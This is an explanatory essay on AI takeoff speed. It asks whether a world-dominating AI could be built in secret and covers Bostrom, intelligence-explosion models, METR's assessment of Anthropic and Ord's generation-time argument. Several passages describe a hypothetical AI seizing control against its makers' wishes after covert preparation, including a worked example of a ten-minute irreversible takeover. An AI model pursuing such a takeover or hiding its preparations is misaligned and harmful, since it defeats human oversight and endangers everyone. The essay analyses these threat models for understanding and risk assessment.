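# Could an AI able to take over the world within minutes be built in secret, and how would a fast takeoff unfold?

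## What the question asks

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as good as human experts at AI research to AI far better than them. Much of the debate is about its speed, because that affects how much time everyone else would have to react. In the worst scenario people worry about, one group, perhaps a company or a government laboratory, secretly develops an AI system able to take over the world. The group then uses the system to do so, or the system does so against its makers' wishes, before anyone outside understands what is happening.

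People sometimes add that this could happen "within minutes", which can mean two things. The system might gain the capability within minutes, going from about as good as a human researcher at noon to more capable than any institution on Earth by a quarter past. Or the group might build the capability over months, through the usual training runs, experiments and failed attempts, and then need only minutes to use it.

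The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because an AI that took a long time to develop could still seize power quickly. Officers can plot a coup for six months and then take the capital overnight. With AI, the two speeds are easier to confuse. Training a large model takes weeks, which is a good objection to the first claim but doesn't rule out a sudden takeover. Likewise, a very quick seizure of power wouldn't show that the AI behind it appeared just as quickly.

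The two claims also need different evidence. Judging the first requires knowing how long AI experiments take and how much each improvement helps with the next. Judging the second requires knowing how much of the world an attacker could reach through a network, and how long it would take to disable the people who would object. Opinion has shifted on the first claim, but that shift has little bearing on the second. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, early discussions centred on whether the change could come literally overnight. Few people now find that plausible, it reports, because experiments and training runs still take time. The overview does treat a change over months as a serious possibility.

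### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of runaway improvement in AI is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, still introduces the subject with Good's passage, including his remark that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

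Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, but his passage on the intelligence explosion adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good did not give a rate in that passage. A machine that took five years to design a slightly better successor would fit his reasoning as well as one that took five seconds. The rate depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which his definition leaves open. Current writers usually use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, to mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. An explosion in this sense could still take far longer than minutes.

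The philosopher Nick Bostrom put times on it. In an early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) might take days rather than years, on the ground that reaching human level looked like much the harder part of the journey. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) then sorted takeoffs into three speeds:

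- slow, over decades or centuries
- moderate, over months or years
- fast, over minutes, hours or days

Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence in general, but more recent discussions tend to measure it from AI that can do AI research. The difference can matter because a system might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at much else.

Bostrom tied the three speeds to what people could do about each. A slow takeoff would leave time to adapt and respond. In a fast one, people would have to rely on preparations they had already made, and "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." That sentence is probably the best short statement of the fear, and it fits the first reading of "within minutes", in which the rise itself is too quick to see.

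Why did he think such speeds possible? Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, sets out his reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and attention. He expected it to rise more steeply after the "crossover", the point past which most of the system's improvement comes from its own work. Since he also expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

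The equation is true by definition, so any prediction drawn from it depends on what is assumed about effort and recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but the doubling time could be a minute or a decade, depending on the constants.

Grace, who rebuilt the argument in ten steps, did not think it held, for a different reason. The step she considered most controversial infers from a lot of effort before the crossover that either growth will be explosive or the crossover is close. She used Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The staff save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This feedback loop is weak, and a project would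 have to supply a large share of its own inputs before the loop sped up its progress much. AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research, so they supply a larger share of their own inputs than Google did in 2014, but how much larger would have to be measured.

The reconstruction concludes that human-level AI will probably become superintelligence "within minutes to years". That range is so wide that a reader could accept all ten steps and still have no view on whether the change would take hours or years.

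The meanings of these terms have changed since. 80,000 Hours contrasts "faster" takeoffs, in which an intelligence explosion lasts three to twelve months, with "slower" ones, in which the acceleration builds over five to twenty years. Its "faster" takeoff is a moderate one on Bostrom's scale. A present-day writer who warns of a fast takeoff may therefore expect the world to change over months rather than hours.

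### What it means to take over

"Taking over the world" here means gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises this as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A firm that outsells all its competitors does not have such a lead, and neither does a state with the strongest army if other states can still deter it.

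Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity put together without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties controlled different copies of it, as usually happens with new technologies.

A discussion under Grace's post shows how hard it is to say when someone has met the definition. Joshua Fox, a commenter, proposed the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs and might have dominated the world by using them on Soviet cities. Another commenter replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. Grace found Fox's case plausible, but added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it could hardly have done the same. Nobody can settle this counterfactual,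 but it shows that even a monopoly on the most destructive weapon of its time may not meet the definition.

The holder of such an advantage might create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't depend on who is in charge or how well they behave, so a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one else could thwart would all qualify.

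An advantage of this kind need not produce a singleton, since its holder may decline to use it, as the United States did in 1945 if Fox is right about the bomb. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form one. He also thought that a singleton might last indefinitely, because surveillance and other security technologies could let it stop every internal challenge. What others do before a singleton forms therefore matters a great deal, since they may not get another chance afterward.

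### Warning, execution and response

Whether others would be late depends on three lengths of time. Warning time runs from the first sign that outsiders notice to the first open move to seize control. Execution time runs from that move to the moment when others can no longer reverse the result. Response time is what others need to understand a sign, decide what to do and act effectively. Others can intervene only if:

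warning time + execution time > response time

None of the writers above puts the question this way. The inequality helps organize the question, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone fills in the numbers. Even when it holds, success isn't guaranteed, because a government with a year to spare can still choose badly or lack any effective response.

The comparison behind it is old. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues worried that AI might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures. Bostrom's three takeoff speeds rest on a similar idea. But both compare the response time with the length of the takeoff, which is not in the inequality and affects warning only through what outsiders see. A nine-month takeoff gives up to nine months of warning if outsiders recognise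 it at the start, and none if the developer hides it until the end. A ten-minute takeoff might follow years of visible data centre construction.

Secrecy reduces the first term, and speed of action reduces the second. A group with enough of both would not need a fast takeoff. Bostrom's sketch of an AI takeover includes a phase of covert preparation before the AI acts openly, and this phase adds to the warning time only if somebody notices it.

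In a hypothetical case, an AI system needs 10 minutes from when it starts acting openly to reach a position that nobody can reverse. The governments that might stop it need nine days to work out what is happening, agree on a response, and carry it out.

Suppose first that the governments have no warning. They then learn of the takeover only when it begins openly, and have 10 minutes to stop it. Their response takes nine days, or 12,960 minutes, which is nearly 1,300 times as long as they have. Even if the system needed a whole day instead of 10 minutes, they would still be eight days late. They could succeed only with a response that takes less than 10 minutes from start to finish, which in practice means one designed, authorised and installed beforehand.

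If they instead have 90 days of warning and nothing else changes, the window is 90 days and 10 minutes, and the response fits into it with 81 days to spare. The speed of the takeover now hardly matters, because a system that needed one second instead of 10 minutes would shorten the margin by less than 10 minutes.

The reassuring result depends on the response time staying at nine days, but that is probably the least stable of the three quantities. The new technologies may lengthen it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months, and that challenges will arrive faster than institutions can handle them. Sandberg (2018) lists a gap between a system's speed and the speed of its oversight as one risk of faster computing.

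Early signs are also likely to be ambiguous. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They add that developers are best placed to track this, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would get far less reliable results. In the invented case, the first sign might be a rumour about a laboratory's internal results, and the governments might spend 91 days arguing over whether it means anything before they begin their nine days of work. The response would then take 100 days, so 90 days of warning would leave them about 10 days late.

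## How AI could speed up its own development

AI research is mostly done at a computer. A researcher thinks of a way to improve a model, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI system that can do part of this work in effect adds to a company's research staff. If the enlarged staff builds a better system, that system can do more of the work, or do it faster, which in effect enlarges the staff again. Good described this loop without saying how fast it would run. Researchers now have rough estimates of its speed, and in November 2026 an outside group published measurements from inside a leading AI company.

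The most detailed recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026). Its authors include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate their own research. They concentrate on software, by which they mean algorithms, training data, code and the way a company runs its research. Better chips would help too, but the factories that make them take years to build, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it has one.

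Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation would add the daily work of about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate starts from the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate, about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. It divides this by 500,000, which is roughly how many tokens models produced on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it does not include any extra computers for the added researchers' experiments.

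The automated staff could then keep growing on the same machines, because each time researchers halve the computing power needed to run a model, the company can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that at today's pace of efficiency gains, the staff would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

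AI companies have already automated a good deal of their own development work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These self-reported figures don't measure how much faster the research goes. If coding took a third of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work only one and a half times as fast.

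### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation of a kind that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the quality of the software, for instance how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which that quality improves over time, t.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the work of people and AI systems together, counted in human researchers.
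- λ (lambda) is how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed.
- β (beta) is how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve.

This is similar to Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, but here researchers can try to estimate the exponents from a field's history.

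Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA, where k is a constant, so software twice as good supplies twice as much labour. This follows directly if the improvement makes models cheaper to run. If it makes them more capable instead, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in that case.

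Putting kA in place of E gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. When software quality doubles, so does the labour supply, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. But improvements also become harder to find, by a factor of 2^1.01, or about 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by about 31% (2.64 / 2.01 ≈ 1.31), and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last one.

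The first doubling takes 4.5 months in their example, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training. Multiplying by 0.76 each time gives:

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 |
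| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine. Reaching that rate takes about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months start when AI can do all the research, which it can't yet. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Their example is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any speedup from going from thousands of researchers to millions.

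The equation also can't hold for long. If the time per doubling kept shrinking by the same ratio, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually, but they don't know how much progress would come first.

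### Diminishing returns

Research has become harder over time in many fields. Chan and colleagues mention computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more people. Researchers can also duplicate one another's work or find a problem hard to divide among themselves. The model accounts for these effects through β and λ, so its results depend on how good the estimates of those two parameters are.

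They come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) looked at the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals, the ranges in which they put a 90% probability on the true value, are wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three ranges include values below 1, where no explosion happens. If the two exponents in the example above were swapped, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, r would be 0.72 and each doubling would take about 31% longer than the last. Nine doublings would take around twelve and a half years instead of 17 months, and progress at the end would be about eleven times slower than at the start.

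The estimates of r may be too high. Over the years they cover, the numbers of AI researchers and computers grew together, so some of the progress attributed to more research may have come from more computing. The λ value of 1.40 suggests this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research. If researchers get in each other's way, the speed should less than double. With a fixed stock of computers, r could be lower than the historical estimates.

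The true value of r could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that come after a model's main training, such as further training on particular skills and better software for using tools. A few brilliant AI researchers might also achieve things that any number of mediocre ones couldn't. The data are crude too. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could make their estimate of r too high or too low.

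Economists have tested these equations where growth was a few percent a year, so even a perfect estimate of r would come from a period of far slower growth than an intelligence explosion would bring. An r somewhat above 1 seems a reasonable central guess, but it's a weak basis for predicting how many months the explosion would take.

### Compute, data and tasks that resist automation

The worked example ignores several other limits, and the most serious is probably the computing power available for experiments. Without new computers, twenty million AI researchers would have to share the machines that a few thousand people use now. This may not matter much if they can test their ideas in small experiments, but most of them would be waiting for computers if ideas had to be tested at close to the scale of the largest models.

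Chan and colleagues report that, in Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more productive by the same proportion, so the experiments have to grow to keep up.

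Nobody has shown that experiments need to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve the predictions. But some improvements barely show up at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains when models are trained with a lot of computing power than when they are trained with little. A company that had tested it only on small models might have underrated it.

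Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies get round this by letting a model make many attempts and learn from those a computer can check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. It suits biology less well, since the check may be a slow laboratory experiment. AI could therefore speed up its own research while progress in other fields lagged.

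The tasks AI can't do might matter most. If 10% of the work still has to be done at human speed, research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI does the other 90%. The company could move its people onto those remaining tasks, which would help up to a point. But the tenfold acceleration in the worked example assumes that almost no such tasks are left.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues modelled this problem in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026) and found that sufficiently fast automation could still cause explosive growth in principle. But their model includes automated progress in hardware as well as software, so it doesn't establish that software alone would be enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back progress. Long training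 runs, which can take three months or more, would also limit the pace, but there is no direct evidence on how much.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said its models had not reached it, as Rodriguez recounts in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to look into the claim. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

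METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff members. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

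The estimate depends on which models it includes. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Lorica, and it falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. Some acceleration seems likely on these numbers, but the figure of two is less certain than the headlines suggested.

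METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI now adds about 0.8 years of progress at the old pace each year, and the other causes of the acceleration add about 0.2. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers, but METR heard of signs that fully autonomous work would matter more soon.

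Staff gave far higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a similar survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026), objecting to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noting that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Even if the staff are right, being 12 times as productive at the tasks AI helps with might make the company as a whole only twice as fast, because the other tasks still take as long as they did.

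Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That's a fair reason for secrecy, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgement.

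METR cautions that its index favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look too impressive. On the other hand, METR could be underestimating the pace if further automation is already speeding up progress. It saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, and this is a difficulty even with public models.

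McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks. On 10 November the company told prospective investors in a filing that it had now met the threshold in its safety policy. It based the decision on its general pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on anything its current models had done (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to a technical document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

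### Whether the loop can keep itself going

A doubling of pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time increase. Suppose AI assistance made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped getting better. Research would run at twice the old pace for a while, then slow down as improvements became harder to find. METR's main figure compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate since, so it can't show by itself whether the rate is still rising. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the rate has to rise with every doubling.

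In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR summarised in a July 2026 note, Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. A software-driven explosion requires at least this. Drawing on that paper, Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed, although newer systems were probably getting close.

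METR's assessment doesn't show that Anthropic has passed that point. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but Anthropic's compute was still growing. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating even if that growth stopped, and nobody has observed what would happen to the pace in that case.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to cause such an explosion. METR's finding weakens his case somewhat, because he wrote before the scores of Anthropic's newest models were public. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to the newsletter thezvi. But AI could double the speed of research while the loop remained too weak to cause an explosion, so Naam's conclusion could still be right even if his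 estimate of the gap needs revising.

There is also some direct evidence about the tasks that are hard for AI. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and AI has done better in other tests. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that produced its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

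These three sceptical or cautious works came out before METR's assessment and lacked its data on the models that Anthropic trained over the summer. Still, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they get most of their speed-up from using AI as an assistant, which fits the failure of the two AI-written papers. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no AI could yet build its own successor, but that one might "in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a piece critical of the company. Until AI can do that, people must do part of the work in each round of improvement, at human speed.

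## Whether the rise itself could take minutes

AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in minutes if the feedback loop kept speeding up until each improvement took almost no time, or if a single discovery produced most of the gain at once.

### Generation time

In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. The growth curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite height before a fixed date. Taken literally, the equation implies that AI would improve without limit in the last minute before that date. Hardly anyone believes this would happen, but if the loop followed such a curve for long enough, the last part of the rise could take minutes.

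The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this kind of growth is harder to get than the equation implies. In the equation, improvement is continuous, and each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. But a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model might take seconds. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

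A fixed generation time rules out an asymptote, where capability would pass every finite level before a given date. If every generation takes a month, a company completes twelve in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, though it may be enormous. An asymptote would require infinitely many generations before the given date, so the time per generation would have to shrink towards zero.

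They would also have to shrink quickly enough. If the rounds take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month, 1/4 and so on, their total length still grows without limit, and there is no asymptote. If each round takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take only two months. Ord proves a general rule, where Tₙ is the length of the nth round and Aₙ is the system's capability after it:

A has a vertical asymptote if and only if T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and Aₙ grows without limit.

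How much capability each round adds has surprisingly little effect on whether growth reaches a vertical asymptote. A system that multiplied its capability by an astronomical factor every round would never reach one if its rounds shortened only as 1/n. If the rounds shortened slightly faster than that, even small and dwindling gains could be enough.

Ord cites an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Speed would grow without limit as the four-year mark approached. But this schedule would hold only if each generation of chips could also be built in half the time of the last.

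Growth can be extremely fast without an asymptote. Ord gives this equation:

dA/dt = A × log A

Ordinary exponential growth has only the A on the right-hand side. The extra factor, log A, rises slowly, but it makes A eventually outgrow every exponential. The time A takes to rise from its starting value, A₀, to a given level is the sum of 1/(A log A) over all the levels in between. That sum grows like log(log A), which is very slow but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so A squares itself at regular intervals. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third.

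AI research might grow like this if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In continuous models, such growth requires a rather exact balance. But Ord shows that if each round takes a minimum amount of time, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind, with no asymptote.

This doesn't rule out a takeoff of minutes, because taking over the world doesn't require infinite growth. Thirty generations of one minute each might be plenty. The important quantity is the shortest generation time a company could reach. Ord doesn't estimate it, but he thinks it very unlikely that it could get arbitrarily close to zero.

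Ord expects that floor to end the acceleration. As AI takes over from people, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into an exponential much faster than today's. Later it levels off, perhaps because researchers have got nearly all they can from silicon chips or neural networks, or because they lack the data to teach some skills. That could happen well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would bring a decade of progress every year.

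### Doublings that take a minute

Chan and colleagues stop their worked example at nine doublings. The continuation below is simple arithmetic on their numbers, not a forecast of theirs. It assumes that each doubling of software quality goes on taking 76% as long as the one before:

| Doublings completed | Software quality (start = 1) | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 12 days |
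| 15 | about 33,000 | 2 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14 hours |
| 30 | about 1 billion | just under an hour |
| 45 | about 35 trillion | about a minute |

The first nine doublings take 17 months, and the other 36 take roughly seven weeks. All the doublings after the twentieth take less than three days combined. The model is therefore as fast as Bostrom's fast takeoff only at the end, when the software is already a million times better than it was when AI took over the research. The AI would have surpassed human experts long before then. Even if the model held throughout, the full takeoff would last about 19 months.

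That assumption almost certainly wouldn't hold. At today's pace of one doubling every four and a half months, 45 doublings of software efficiency would take about 17 years, and nobody knows whether software can improve that much. If those doublings made a three-month training run 35 trillion times as efficient, and the same machines still shared the work, it would finish in about a fifth of a microsecond, which is too short for a signal to cross a large data centre and come back.

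The table gives doubling times, which Ord distinguishes from generation times, the time each round of improvement takes. If each round still took a month, software could double every minute on average only if each round produced about 43,800 doublings. In practice, a company would need rounds that last minutes to get one-minute doublings.

### What would slow the loop first

The longest step today is the main training run, which takes three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a new training run, a takeoff would take at least three months.

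Efficiency gains could be used to shorten training. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson imagined that AI researchers had found improvements that together made training 10,000 times as efficient. The company could then train the next model for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold gain. Cutting training from three months to one minute, however, would mean using about 130,000 times less computing. The company would need 17 doublings of efficiency just to train the same model in that time, before it could make a better one. In the series above, the seventeenth doubling comes more than 18 months after full automation.

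A company can also improve a model without repeating the main training run. Davidson says that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, often takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. On the same machines, 1% of a three-month run is still about 22 hours. Changes to a model's instructions, or to the software that lets it use tools, need no training, and an AI might make them in seconds. These improvement loops could plausibly run within minutes, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

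Davidson thinks the need for experiments is the strongest objection to very fast progress, though not a decisive one. Some experiments take weeks. A company with enough computers can run many at once, but this doesn't help when researchers need one result before they can design the next test. If a major advance took a thousand experiments done one after another, and each took only an hour, it would take about six weeks however many AI researchers were available. Millions of AI researchers might find ways to skip steps or learn more from each one, but they would have to find a great many to get from weeks to minutes.

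*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, argues more broadly that a capable system would have many parts, that getting them to work together would take trial and error, and that adding computers speeds up only the calculations that can be split into pieces. It calls a rise within days or hours "simply absurd" because no research project has ever moved that quickly. But humans ran all of those projects, so their speed is good evidence of how long it will take to reach AI that can do research, and much weaker evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards.

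More researchers can't always replace better ones, either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of its existing AI, from capability, which lets the AI do things it couldn't do before. It finds that the slower of the two sets the pace. If AI became a thousand times cheaper to run overnight but no more capable, the tasks that none of the copies could do would soon hold up research.

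With present methods, rounds of improvement lasting minutes seem possible only for small adjustments to an existing model. Rounds that add major new abilities would probably take weeks at first, and might shorten to days or hours after a lot of progress. A radically different way of building AI could change this, and people who expect a sudden jump usually have such a method in mind.

### The case for a jump

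Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point make a fast, local leap in ability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, so a rise within minutes was an extreme case even in that debate.

He thought that a few missing insights might be holding AI back. A system that lacked one of them could look hopeless, then improve enormously once a programmer, or the system itself, found it. There might also be far more computing power available than the system was using, so a working program could grow by a large factor just by spreading to more machines.

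Yudkowsky also argued from self-modification. Evolution shaped the human brain, and people used their brains to build science and culture, but they couldn't redesign the brain itself. An AI could rewrite its own code, then use the improved version to rewrite it again. He saw this as a new kind of process, so he thought growth rates from human history were a poor guide to its speed.

He also pointed to the step from apes to humans. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same overall structure, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. If fairly small changes to a brain made that much difference, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

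Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of everybody else, though he didn't dispute that machines would one day do most mental work better than people, or that the economy might then grow much faster. He thought intelligence is a collection of many abilities, and that most progress comes from many small innovations that spread through sale and imitation. A lone project would therefore have to out-innovate the whole world with a small fraction of its resources.

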